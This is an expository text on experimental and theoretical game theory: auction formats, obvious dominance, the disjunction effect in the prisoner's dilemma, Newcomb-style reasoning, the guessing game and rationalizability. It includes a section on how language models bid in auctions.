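Kagel, Harstad and Levin had compared the two kinds of auction using only two groups for each. Li repeated the comparison with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed-bid second-price auctions and half played ten clock auctions. Each participant's value for a cash prize was the sum of a shared group number between $10 and $110 and a private number between $0 and $20. Participants knew only their own total, and the instructions did not mention dominant strategies.

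Clock auctions might do better just because people have seen auctions with rising prices before. To test this, each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant with a random surcharge of up to $3. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the second-highest bid by more than the surcharge, and she then paid the second-highest bid plus the surcharge. In the clock version, the price rose by the amount of the surcharge after the last rival left, and the remaining bidder won if she stayed until it stopped.

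The table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone played the dominant strategy.

| | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

If all bidders had played their dominant strategies, the winner of a standard auction would have made about $4 on average, so the typical error with sealed bids was larger than the winner's average profit.

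In the last part of the experiment, four cash prizes, worth between $0 and $1.25, went to the four members of a group in order of priority. In some groups, everyone submitted a ranking of the prizes, and the computer gave each person in turn the highest-ranked prize on her list that was still available. In others, the members took turns picking a prize. Everyone could see what the prizes were worth, so nobody had to guess anyone's preferences, and ranking the prizes by value was a dominant strategy. Yet 36% of the games with lists ended differently than they would have if everyone had played a dominant strategy, compared with 7% of the games in which people picked in turn. When 404 other students played once for prizes of up to $15, the figures were 40% and 8%.

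The most common mistake was to list the second-best prize first and the best prize second. Spite, which Andreoni and colleagues suspected in their auctions, is a less natural explanation here, because the prizes add up to the same total however the group divides them. Wrong beliefs about the other participants don't explain much either, since only a participant certain that the best prize would be gone could expect to lose nothing by listing it second. In the one-shot games, participants who submitted a wrong list earned $2.30 less on average than they would have earned with an honest one.

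### Watching, bidding and seeing rivals leave

A clock auction differs from a sealed-bid auction in several ways at once. Bidders watch the price rise, they make many small decisions instead of one large one, and they see their rivals leave. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) repeated Li's auctions in Berlin and added versions in between. In one of these, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock, which removed each bidder automatically when it reached her bid. In another, they bid live on the clock but could not see anyone leave. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, reports how much each change contributed to the total reduction in errors:

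| Change | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|
| Watching a clock after bidding | about half |
| Bidding live on the clock | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Seeing rivals leave | almost 40% |

Of these changes, only live bidding makes truthful bidding obviously dominant. Watching a clock after submitting a sealed bid does not, so obvious dominance predicts no gain from watching, yet watching helped most. However, the shares leave out the first three rounds, when people who bid live made much smaller errors. Participants in every version began by bidding too low, and only those with plain sealed bids went on to overbid regularly.

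The benefit of seeing rivals leave is puzzling, because under private values a rival's exit gives Ann no reason to change when she leaves. In Andreoni and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, participants bid truthfully less often when they knew their rivals' values. Timing may matter, since rivals' exits had a significant effect only on participants who saw them while still bidding.

### Comparing neighboring bids

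Zhang, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, has a different explanation of why a clock helps. Suppose a bidder values an object at $3.50 and may bid any whole number of dollars up to $7. If two or more people share the highest bid, the seller keeps the object. The bidder's dominant bid is $4. To compare it directly with $7, she has to consider three cases, in which the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. In each case, a bid of $7 wins at a loss and a bid of $4 doesn't win.

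But if she compares bids that are only a dollar apart, she has to consider just one case each time. Raising a bid from *b* to *b* + 1 makes a difference only if the highest rival bid is exactly *b*. She then wins at a price of *b* instead of tying, and gains *v* − *b*, where *v* is her value.

| Change in her bid | Matters only if the highest rival bid is | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| $2 to $3 | $2 | $1.50 |
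| $3 to $4 | $3 | $0.50 |
| $4 to $5 | $4 | −$0.50 |
| $5 to $6 | $5 | −$1.50 |

From any starting bid, she can keep moving to a better neighboring bid until she reaches $4. Each new bid does at least as well as the previous one whatever her rivals do, so $4 does at least as well as the bid she started from. Zhang calls a rule *local improvement solvable* if every such series of moves ends at a dominant strategy.

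The sealed-bid auction has this property, but the bidder submits only a single number and may never think to compare neighboring bids. In a clock auction, she has to make that comparison at each price, when she decides whether to leave now or stay for one more step. Watching a clock play out a sealed bid may also draw her attention to the comparison. Zhang therefore attributes the half of the improvement that came from watching to the comparison of neighboring bids, and at most the 12% that came from bidding live to obvious dominance. He attributes the remaining 40% or so to learning, which neither theory covers.

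He acknowledges a weakness in this reading. Participants saw the clock only after they had bid, so they may simply have learned from watching what happened to their bids. His theory also doesn't explain why people in sealed-bid auctions bid too high rather than too low.

Some of the evidence he collects favors obvious dominance. In an experiment by Bó and Hakimov (2024), participants received objects in order of priority, as in Li's prize games. In one version they picked one object at a time, but the procedure could reject a pick and make them choose again, so honest picking was not obviously dominant. They played truthfully 75% of the time, hardly more than the 72% when they submitted lists. When picks were final, which makes honesty obviously dominant, they played truthfully 98% of the time. However, they did not receive better objects than when picks could be rejected, so many of the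 extra mistakes in that version must have been harmless.

Obvious dominance can also misjudge how hard a game is. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 20 times the other's. Raising her number by one earns a player exactly one more, whatever the other does, so she can easily see that she should pick 10. But the worst result of picking 10 is 10, and the best result of picking 9 is 209, so 10 is not obviously dominant. Nagel and Saitto have replaced the yes-or-no test with a ranking of strategy-proof rules by how much contingent reasoning they require, and games of this kind still rank as maximally complex. But the ranking can separate rules that all fail the yes-or-no test. Among the ways of selling several identical items that give the same results as Vickrey's pricing, the economist Lawrence Ausubel's rising-price auction ranks as the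 simplest, although it isn't obviously strategy-proof for bidders who want more than one item.

Zhang uses sudoku to show the opposite error. The solver has no opponents, so each way of filling the grid has only one possible result, and filling it correctly is obviously dominant. People still find the puzzle hard because they have to search for the solution. Comparing neighboring grids doesn't help them, since correcting one of two wrong cells still leaves the puzzle unsolved. Li similarly concedes that under his own definition, any multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy.

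### Better steps without better outcomes

Even when people recognize the right action more often, the outcome may not improve. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had 160 students at Texas A&M University work in pairs to divide 20 units of a good. The units could be hours of tutoring that two teaching assistants must share, each with a preferred number. Under the *uniform rule*, if one wants more than 10 hours and the other wants fewer, the one whose preferred number is closer to 10 gets that many hours and the other gets the rest. Otherwise, both get 10. If they want 17 and 5, for example, they get 15 and 5.

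Reporting one's preferred number is a dominant strategy. When participants reported a number directly, pairs reached the rule's intended outcome about half the time, often with reports that were not dominant. In an obviously strategy-proof version, both members of a pair started at 10 hours and moved one hour at a time in opposite directions until either person stopped. At each step, participants acted in line with a dominant strategy more often than in any other version. But they had to choose correctly several times in a row, and mistakes that still led to the intended outcome under direct reporting often no longer did. Overall, pairs reached the intended outcome no more often than with direct reporting.

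The most successful version kept the direct reports but gave participants time to adjust them while seeing their partner's current report and what each of their own options would give them. Under the uniform rule, a pair reaches the right outcome if one of them reports truthfully and the other only finds a best response, which is the kind of safeguard Saijo and colleagues had wanted rules to provide. The feedback gave participants a good prediction of their partner's final report, although a player with a dominant strategy should not need one.

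### Language models as bidders

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran similar tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They chose four main models, from 2024 and 2025, that could follow the tasks but still made mistakes. The results show how error-prone bidders respond to different auction formats and instructions, not what the best models can do. Each model bid against two others, with values between $0 and $49. The table gives the average difference between bid and value.

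| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models bid too low with sealed bids, whereas people tend to bid too high. Every model bid closer to its value in the clock auction. Seeing rivals leave cannot explain the improvement, because the models were not shown when rivals left. In the short plans the models wrote before each bid, the most common plan with sealed bids was to bid a little below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, the second-highest or the third-highest bid.

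Zhu and colleagues also tried adding prompts to the sealed-bid instructions. One asked the model what it expected the other bidders to do, and whether this affected what it should do. Expectations about other bidders should not affect the bid, but the average distance between bid and value rose from $3.16 to $3.93, and it rose for all four models. Asking what the other bidders expected of the model raised the distance to $3.87, though this increase was not statistically significant. A prompt about common knowledge of rationality reduced the distance to $2.13, perhaps because it stated that rational bidders would converge and did not ask for a forecast. Another prompt, which explained what happens if a bidder wins or loses and that her bid doesn't determine what she pays, reduced the distance from $3.20 to $1.29. None of these effects is significant in a stricter test that treats each model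 as a single observation.

The models made similar mistakes when they played students ranking four schools under deferred acceptance, a rule for assigning school places that makes honest ranking a dominant strategy. On average, they put 4.2% of the pairs of schools in the wrong order. The share rose to 5.1% when they were asked to predict the other students' rankings, and to 9.1% when they were asked what the others expected of them. It fell to 0.2% when they were reminded that a rejection only sends the application to the next school.

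For some sets of school priorities, including those in this experiment, deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version, in which students answer questions about one school at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 16 of 194 decisions wrong and Gemma got 3 of 210 wrong, while the other two models made no mistakes. We can't tell whether the questions helped, because a wrong answer to one of them is not comparable to a misplaced pair in a full ranking.

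In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report results for four more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With sealed bids, these models' bids differed from their values by only $0.03 on average, so the prompts that had helped the weaker models had almost no error to correct. But two of the models did worse when the same auction was described differently, with the other bids setting a "price to win". Gemini 2.5 Flash's bids then differed from its value by $2.24 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5, which had been bidding exactly its value, was off by $8.70. Many of Claude Sonnet 5's plans under this wording contained a formal derivation of the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, (*n* − 1)/*n* of the bidder's value.

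## The prisoner's dilemma: whether learning the other's choice should matter

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a deal for testifying against the other. A suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by testifying. Experimenters usually drop the story and pay the players in money or points. Pothos and Busemeyer (2009), in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, use these payoffs:

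| | cooperate | defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 20, 20 | 5, 25 |
| **Defect** | 25, 5 | 10, 10 |

Defecting gives Ann 5 more than cooperating whether Bob cooperates (25 against 20) or defects (10 against 5), so it is strictly dominant. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *p*, she expects 10 + 15*p* from defecting and 5 + 15*p* from cooperating. The gap is 5 for every *p*, even if she is certain of his choice. Defection is therefore her only best response to any belief, whereas truthful bidding in a second-price auction is the only best response to cautious beliefs. Defection is also strictly dominant for Bob, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

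Ann can also reach this conclusion without using probabilities. If she would defect if she knew Bob had cooperated, and would also defect if she knew he had defected, she should defect without knowing which he did. The statistician Leonard Savage made this reasoning an axiom of his 1954 theory of decision and called it the *sure-thing principle*. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* quotes his example of a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he buys without waiting for the result.

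The principle does not apply if Ann would rather cooperate with someone who has cooperated. But if she would defect whether Bob had cooperated or defected, for whatever reasons, learning his choice should make no difference.

### Cooperating only in ignorance

Learning the other player's choice made a difference to many of the participants in an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), described in *Thinking through uncertainty*. They played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and were told that they faced a different student each time. They were also told that they had been randomly selected for a bonus group, whose members would sometimes learn the other student's choice before making their own. Each game appeared in three versions. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) reports that participants cooperated 3% of the time when they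 knew the other student had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know the other's choice.

A participant therefore cooperated in one or both of the informed versions of a game at most 19% of the time (3% plus 16%). So at least 18% of the time, a participant defected in both informed versions but cooperated when not told the other player's choice. Shafir and Tversky called this the *disjunction effect*.

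One explanation is that people don't work through the cases. Defection isn't obviously dominant, because its worst result (10) is below the best result of cooperating (20). Ann therefore needs contingent reasoning to see that defecting is better. If she is told what Bob chose, she has only one case to consider.

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, suggest a related explanation, that people may have good but different reasons for the same action in each case, and lack a clear reason when they don't know which case they are in. Hristova and Grinberg (2010), in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, say that a player in the prisoner's dilemma may defect against a cooperator to get the higher payoff, and against a defector to punish him and avoid the lowest payoff.

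Shafir and Tversky also considered that learning the other's choice may change how a player sees the game. Before Ann knows the other player's choice, she may think about what would be best for both of them. Once she knows it, the result depends on her alone, and she may think only of herself. If what she wants changes in this way, she isn't making a mistake in reasoning.

Their most curious suggestion was *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as if their own choice could influence the other player's, although they know that it can't. A player who wants both to cooperate might then cooperate in the hope that the other will too, but this makes no sense once the player knows what the other has chosen.

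### Later experiments

*Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) collects results from several later versions of the experiment, including those by Busemeyer and colleagues, Li and Taplin (*Examining whether there is a disjunction effect in prisoner's dilemma games*, 2002), and Croson (*The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, 1999). Croson asked participants what they expected the other player to do instead of telling them. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 72 students each played 150 rounds against opponents they did not know were fictitious. The table gives cooperation rates.

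| Experiment | Other defects | Other cooperates | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |
| Xin and colleagues | 20% | 30% | 36% |

People cooperated most when they didn't know the other player's choice in all five experiments, but in Croson's experiment the margin was only two points. Li and Taplin's figures are averages over seven games, and three of those games showed no disjunction effect.

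Hristova and Grinberg tested two of the explanations by having people play against a computer. If the effect arises because the comparison is hard, rounder numbers should weaken it, so some games had payoffs such as 106, 94, 41 and 32 and others had payoffs such as 100, 90, 40 and 30. If it arises because people feel that they can influence their opponent, it should weaken when they know that the computer fixed all its moves before the session began, so a second group was told this.

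| Cooperation rate | Computer defects | Computer cooperates | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward payoffs | 12% | 11% | 27% |
| Round payoffs | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| Awkward payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 7% | 12% | 21% |
| Round payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 10% | 16% | 14% |

Cooperation among players who didn't know the other's choice was significantly higher than in both other conditions only when the payoffs were awkward and fixed moves were not mentioned. Both changes therefore seem to help. But the groups had just 33 and 27 members, and the effect in the second and third rows may have shrunk without disappearing.

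Xin and colleagues examined whether concern for others played a role. They used response times to separate a participant's initial leaning from the strength of the preference she formed while deciding. Participants initially leaned less towards cooperation when they knew that the opponent had defected, but their average leaning was the same whether they knew that he had cooperated or didn't know his choice. The difference in cooperation between those last two conditions must therefore have come mainly from deliberation, during which participants favored defection less strongly when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

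Tversky and Shafir had found the same pattern in a gambling experiment, but that finding has held up less well. Participants imagined they had just taken a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could take it again. Pothos and Busemeyer report that 69% accepted the second bet after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% when they didn't know the outcome of the first. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Ziano and colleagues failed to reproduce this finding in 2021, although they did reproduce a related one about paying for information.

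Some psychologists have also used quantum probability to explain the effect. If every uninformed player expects either defection or cooperation, and acts as she would if she knew it, the cooperation rate among uninformed players should lie between the rates for players told that the other defected and players told that the other cooperated. Pothos and Busemeyer use the probability rules of quantum theory, which allow a rate outside that range, and assume that people adjust their beliefs about the opponent to match what they intend to do themselves. Nasu and Maruyama reply that ordinary probability is enough, because people who are unsure may behave differently from people who are certain. That seems right, but their model can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 100%, so its fit to these rates is no evidence for it. The model also doesn't justify cooperating when unsure, since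 a player gets 5 more by defecting, however likely she thinks the other is to cooperate.

### When the other player can respond

A student would be wrong to reason that studying for an exam is a waste of time whether she is going to pass or fail, because studying affects the result. Savage's businessman can ignore this problem because his purchase won't affect the election. Ann's argument for defecting similarly assumes that Bob's choice doesn't depend on hers. If it does, she may have to compare mutual cooperation, worth 20, with mutual defection, worth 10.

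Repeated play is the most familiar case. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that Ann and Bob play again, and that Bob follows the *grim* strategy of cooperating until Ann defects and defecting ever after. If she always cooperates, she expects a total of 20/(1 − δ). If she always defects, she gets 25 once and 10 in every later round, for an expected total of

25 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

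Cooperating is better when δ is above one third. But if Bob always defects, Ann does best to defect from the start. No plan for the repeated game is best against both strategies, so she has to predict which one he is using.

Even when people know the other player's strategy, they may not find the best response. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer and told them it followed the grim strategy. Only 1% to 3% of the participants always made the choices that rational choice theory predicts, and only 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time.

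Bob may also respond within a single round if he can detect what Ann is about to do. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players whose plans can be detected this way *translucent*. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a firm *r*, and being sued costs it *p*. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would sue only if it found out. Cooperating then gives the firm 0 and suing gives it *r* − ε*p* on average, so it should cooperate if ε*p* is greater than *r*. In Ann's game, *r* is 5 and *p* is 15, so she should cooperate if she believes the chance of detection is above one third. Halpern and Pass suggest that people's faces may similarly reveal their plans.

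The usual definition of rationality holds a player's conjecture fixed while she compares her options. Halpern and Pass instead ask what she thinks the others would do if she switched to each alternative. If she may believe anything about their reactions, Halpern and Pass can rule out a strategy only when its best result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. Cooperating can give Ann 20 and defecting can give her as little as 10, so a rational Ann may cooperate. Li's test also compares best and worst cases, but here Ann may be right to compare results that depend on different choices by Bob.

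One could object that a game with leaks is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since Bob now has a chance to reply. Halpern and Pass considered adding the leaks and replies to the game itself, but found this complicated because the replies could leak too. Either way, Ann has to judge how likely Bob is to notice her plan and what he would do about it.

### Near-copies who choose alike

Now suppose that Bob can't detect anything, but thinks so much like Ann that she sees a 90% chance that he will choose as she does, whichever choice she makes. If she treats her own choice as evidence about his, her expected payoffs are

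0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 from cooperating and

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5 from defecting.

By this calculation, she should cooperate. But her choice has no effect on Bob's, and if she holds fixed the probability that he cooperates, defecting gives her 5 more whatever that probability is. Philosophers call the first way of calculating *evidential* decision theory and the second *causal* decision theory.

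The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that this dispute is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you may take $1,000 from a transparent box. You also receive an opaque box, which contains $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Your choice can't change what is in the opaque box. Lewis describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player may take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other leaves theirs.

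He turns one problem into the other by pointing out that a good way to predict your choice is to put a replica of you in the same situation and watch what it does. Nobody has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on what the replica does. The replica needn't be perfect, and the most readily available one is another person facing the same choice, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the other prisoner.

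Evidential reasoning can favor declining the thousand even if the likeness between them is slight. It does so if the chance of a match, averaged over your two choices, is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is now the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, this threshold is 50.05%. In Ann's game, defecting gains her 5 and Bob's cooperation is worth 15 to her, so *r* is one third and the threshold is two thirds, well below her 90%.

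Defenders of cooperation can point out that, among many pairs of such near-copies, cooperators average 18.5 and defectors only 11.5. Lewis accepted that people who decline the thousand will probably get their million, but he still thought it rational to take the thousand, however alike the players are. Each cooperator would have got 5 more by defecting, receiving 25 instead of 20 if the partner cooperated and 10 instead of 5 if the partner defected. On this view, cooperators did better on average because their partners cooperated more often.

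Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagined a universe whose other half contains his exact double. If he throws a stone, so does the double, so he can make sure that a stone flies in the other half by throwing one here. He called this *quasi-causing*, and considered it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". This argument is most persuasive for perfect doubles. At 90%, Ann can't guarantee anything about Bob, and her case for cooperating depends on the averages.

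It also matters why the players are alike. Schmidt-Petri argues that two players who want to maximize their payoffs will choose alike simply because the game is symmetric. But if they are alike only in following dominance, both will defect. To justify cooperating, Ann must think that Bob would probably match her choice whether she defected or cooperated.

On the causal view, Ann needs to know only that she can't influence Bob, while on the evidential view she also has to judge whether the chance that their choices match is above two thirds. Defenders of both views agree on the payoffs, so the payoffs can't settle which view is right.

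Evidential reasoning would also produce the pattern that Shafir and Tversky found. Once Ann knows what Bob did, her own choice tells her nothing new about his, and she should defect. Before she knows, she should cooperate if he is enough like her. Shafir and Tversky saw the pattern as a mistake, and interpreted Newcomb's problem as another case in which people fail to think through each possibility separately. Their participants were also playing against strangers. If two strangers' choices are independent, the chance of a match, averaged over a player's two options, is exactly 50%, which is too low to justify cooperating on either view. People may still overestimate how likely others are to choose as they do. Daley and Sadowski's *Foundations for Cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* models players who behave as if their expectations about the opponent change, to varying degrees, with their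 own choice.

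## Guessing two-thirds of the average: from own rationality to others' rationality

In a guessing game, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Players who tie split it. The number of other players determines whether Ann has to predict their choices.

She doesn't if Bob is her only opponent. The average of two different numbers is halfway between them, and two-thirds of the average is below that, so the lower number is always closer to it. The table compares choosing 0 with choosing some positive number *x*.

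| Bob chooses | Ann chooses 0 | Ann chooses *x* |
|---|---|---|
| more than *x* | wins | wins |
| exactly *x* | wins | ties |
| less than *x* but more than 0 | wins | loses |
| 0 | ties | loses |

Zero is never worse than *x* and sometimes better, so it is weakly dominant.

With more players, a player who chooses zero can lose. Suppose Bob chooses 30 and Matt chooses 60. If Ann chooses 0, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so Bob wins. If she instead chooses 20, the target is about 24.4 and she wins.

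In a large group, Ann can still rule out some numbers on her own. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66⅔. Choosing 66⅔ is never worse than choosing a higher number, and is better if, for example, everyone else chooses that same higher number. To go further, she needs beliefs about the others. If they also avoid numbers above 66⅔, the target can't be above 44.4, so she can rule out everything higher. This procedure, called *iterated deletion*, removes dominated strategies, then those that become dominated in the smaller game, and so on.

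| Round | Highest number left | What it requires of Ann |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | She is rational |
| 2 | 44.4 | She also believes that the others are rational |
| 3 | 29.6 | She also believes that the others believe everyone is rational |

Rationality here includes avoiding weakly dominated choices. After *k* rounds of deletion, the highest number left is 100 × (2/3)*ᵏ*. Ten rounds reduce it to 1.7, but no finite number of rounds reduces it to zero. Everyone choosing zero is a Nash equilibrium for any number of players, but in a large group Ann needs an endless series of beliefs about the others to reach it by deletion.

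### Playing in pairs and in groups

Most people choose positive numbers in large groups, and their choices alone don't reveal why. Someone who can think only three steps ahead chooses the same number as a perfect reasoner who expects the others to think only two steps ahead. *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007) cites a study of newspaper readers who had entered such a contest. Almost half of those who sent in comments argued that zero was the equilibrium. But 80% of these readers chose a positive number because they expected some of the others to do so, and most of them chose numbers below 10.

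Grosskopf and Nagel used the two-player game to separate the two explanations, because a player in that game can choose zero without trusting her opponent to be rational. They recruited first-year students in Barcelona who had no training in game theory. Of these, 132 played ten rounds against a fixed partner and then four rounds in a single group of everyone in their session, between 10 and 18 people.

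In the first round, only 13 of the 132 students chose zero, and 28 chose a number above 50. A positive number can be a best response in the two-player game, but only for someone certain that her partner will choose a higher one. If Ann is certain that Bob will choose 50, she can win with 20 as surely as with 0. It is hard to believe that all 28 students who chose more than 50 were certain that their partners would choose even higher numbers.

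What the students learned after each round made a large difference to how they played later.

| Feedback after each round | Chose zero in round ten |
|---|---|
| Partner's number, target and own winnings | 73.5% (25 of 34) |
| Own winnings only | 26.1% (12 of 46) |
| None | 25.0% (13 of 52) |

Even with full feedback, learning was slow. Students who had just lost a round lowered their number 75% of the time but went straight to zero only about 15% of the time. In 39% of cases, the new number was lower but still above the one that had just beaten them. One student wrote in the seventh round that the lower number always wins and that zero is the lowest possible. His partner chose zero in the tenth round because he had seen it win and wanted to find out whether it would work for him too. Grosskopf and Nagel concluded that most students reached zero by adapting to what they saw, often after one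 member of the pair had found the answer.

When students with full feedback moved from pairs to the large group, most of them raised their numbers. So did most of another 36 students who moved from the group to pairs, where a higher number can never help. The increase therefore looks largely like a habit of starting afresh when a new game begins. Students who understood that zero always wins in pairs, but doubted that everyone in the group would choose it, would raise their numbers only when moving to the group. A minority did change their choices in line with this reasoning. Of the 34 students who began in pairs, 8 went from zero to a positive number when they joined the group, and of the 36 who began in the group, 6 went from a positive number to zero when they moved to pairs.

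Grosskopf and Nagel infer that people in large groups choose positive numbers mostly because their own reasoning is limited, not because they doubt others. The newspaper readers' comments suggest that this isn't true of everyone, but it seems right for most of the students.

In *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, Chou, McConnell and colleagues (2009) blamed the failure to choose zero on how experimenters present the game. They found that many participants did not understand the *game form*, meaning how choices lead to outcomes and payoffs. When they presented a simple equivalent of the two-player game in a familiar setting, participants chose the weakly dominant strategy. People who fail to choose zero may therefore be able to reason strategically about a game they understand. This doesn't support the idea that they chose positive numbers out of distrust, since someone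 who has misread the rules is not yet thinking about whether to trust her opponent.

In *The one player guessing game*, Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) measured this misunderstanding by removing the opponent. Each of 80 participants in Berlin chose both numbers and earned more for each number the closer it was to two-thirds of their average. Participants didn't have to predict anyone else's choice, and they earned the most by choosing zero twice, but only 31% did so.

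The same people then played in pairs, again with pay that depended on distance from the target. Under this rule, Ann's best response is half of what she expects Bob to choose. If she expects 40, she should choose 20, because two-thirds of the average of 20 and 40 is 20. Zero is no longer weakly dominant, so she has to predict his number again. Of the 25 people who had solved the one-player game, 24 chose zero, although a small positive number would have earned them more against the others' average choice. By that measure, they did no better than those who hadn't solved it.

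### Common belief in rationality

Paying players by their distance from the target also means that each round deletes only strictly dominated numbers. Bob can't choose more than 100, so 50 is strictly better for Ann than any higher number. If she believes that he is rational, she expects at most 50 from him and should choose at most 25. The next round lowers the limit to 12.5, and only zero survives every round.

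The economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently generalized this reasoning in 1984. We first delete every strategy that is not a best response to any conjecture about what the other players will do. We then repeat this, allowing only conjectures about the strategies still left, until there is nothing more to delete. The remaining strategies are called *rationalizable*. In finite two-player games, this gives the same result as iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, as long as we also delete strategies that are strictly worse than some mixture of others.

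Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, discusses the theorem connecting this procedure to beliefs. In finite games, the rationalizable strategies are exactly those players can choose under *rationality and common belief in rationality*, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is rational, and so on without end.

One direction of the proof follows the rounds of deletion. If Ann is rational, her choice survives the first round. If she also believes that Bob is rational, her conjecture includes only those of his strategies that survived the first round, so her choice survives the second round, and so on. For the other direction, suppose that deletion has stopped. Each of Ann's remaining strategies is then a best response to some conjecture about Bob's remaining strategies, and each of his is a best response to some conjecture about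 hers. We can therefore justify any of her remaining strategies by an endless chain of conjectures in which both players are always rational.

*Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) derives rationalizability without assuming common knowledge of rationality. It relies instead on a condition called inheritance. If we delete strategies that a solution concept did not select in a game, the concept must still select everything it selected before. Rationalizability is the most permissive concept that satisfies this condition and selects only strategies that are best responses to some conjecture.

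Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems about Nash equilibrium assume that players know each other's conjectures. Players can choose rationalizable strategies without this knowledge, but rationalizability often rules out very little. In the coordination game and matching pennies, every strategy is rationalizable.

In the original two-player guessing game, the closer number takes the whole prize. If Ann is cautious, she gets to zero in one step, without any belief about Bob's rationality. Suppose instead that the players need not be cautious and may choose only whole numbers. Choosing 100 can at best tie, and a lower number would then have won outright, so 100 is never a best response. Once both players rule out 100, the same argument removes 99, then 98, and so on. Ann reaches zero after a hundred rounds, each of which needs a further layer of belief about Bob. If decimals are allowed, as they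 were in Barcelona, the process stops after removing 100, because any lower number is a best response to a rival who is certain to choose something higher.

### Why weak dominance is harder to repeat

Since caution is so effective in one round, it is tempting to apply it in every round. But when we repeatedly delete weakly dominated strategies, the result can depend on the order in which we delete them. Consider this game, again with Ann's payoff first:

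| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Up and Down. If we delete Up first, Right weakly dominates Left for Bob. Deleting Left then leaves Ann with a payoff of 2. If we delete Down first, Left weakly dominates Right, and Ann ends up with 1. If we delete Up and Down together, Bob gets 1 either way, so he keeps both strategies.

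In finite games, the order in which we delete strictly dominated strategies doesn't affect the result. A strategy that is better in every case stays better when we remove some of the cases, whereas weak dominance may depend on a single case that a later deletion removes. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) notes that applying caution again in every round makes the result depend on the order of deletion.

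In infinite games, the order of deletion can affect the result even when players delete only strictly dominated strategies. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2026) gives the example of a person who picks a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Every number is strictly dominated by a higher one. She could first delete everything above ½ and then everything below it, which would leave ½ as the apparent solution. If she may also delete numbers because they are worse than ones she has already deleted, the result no longer depends on the order, and in this example no number survives.

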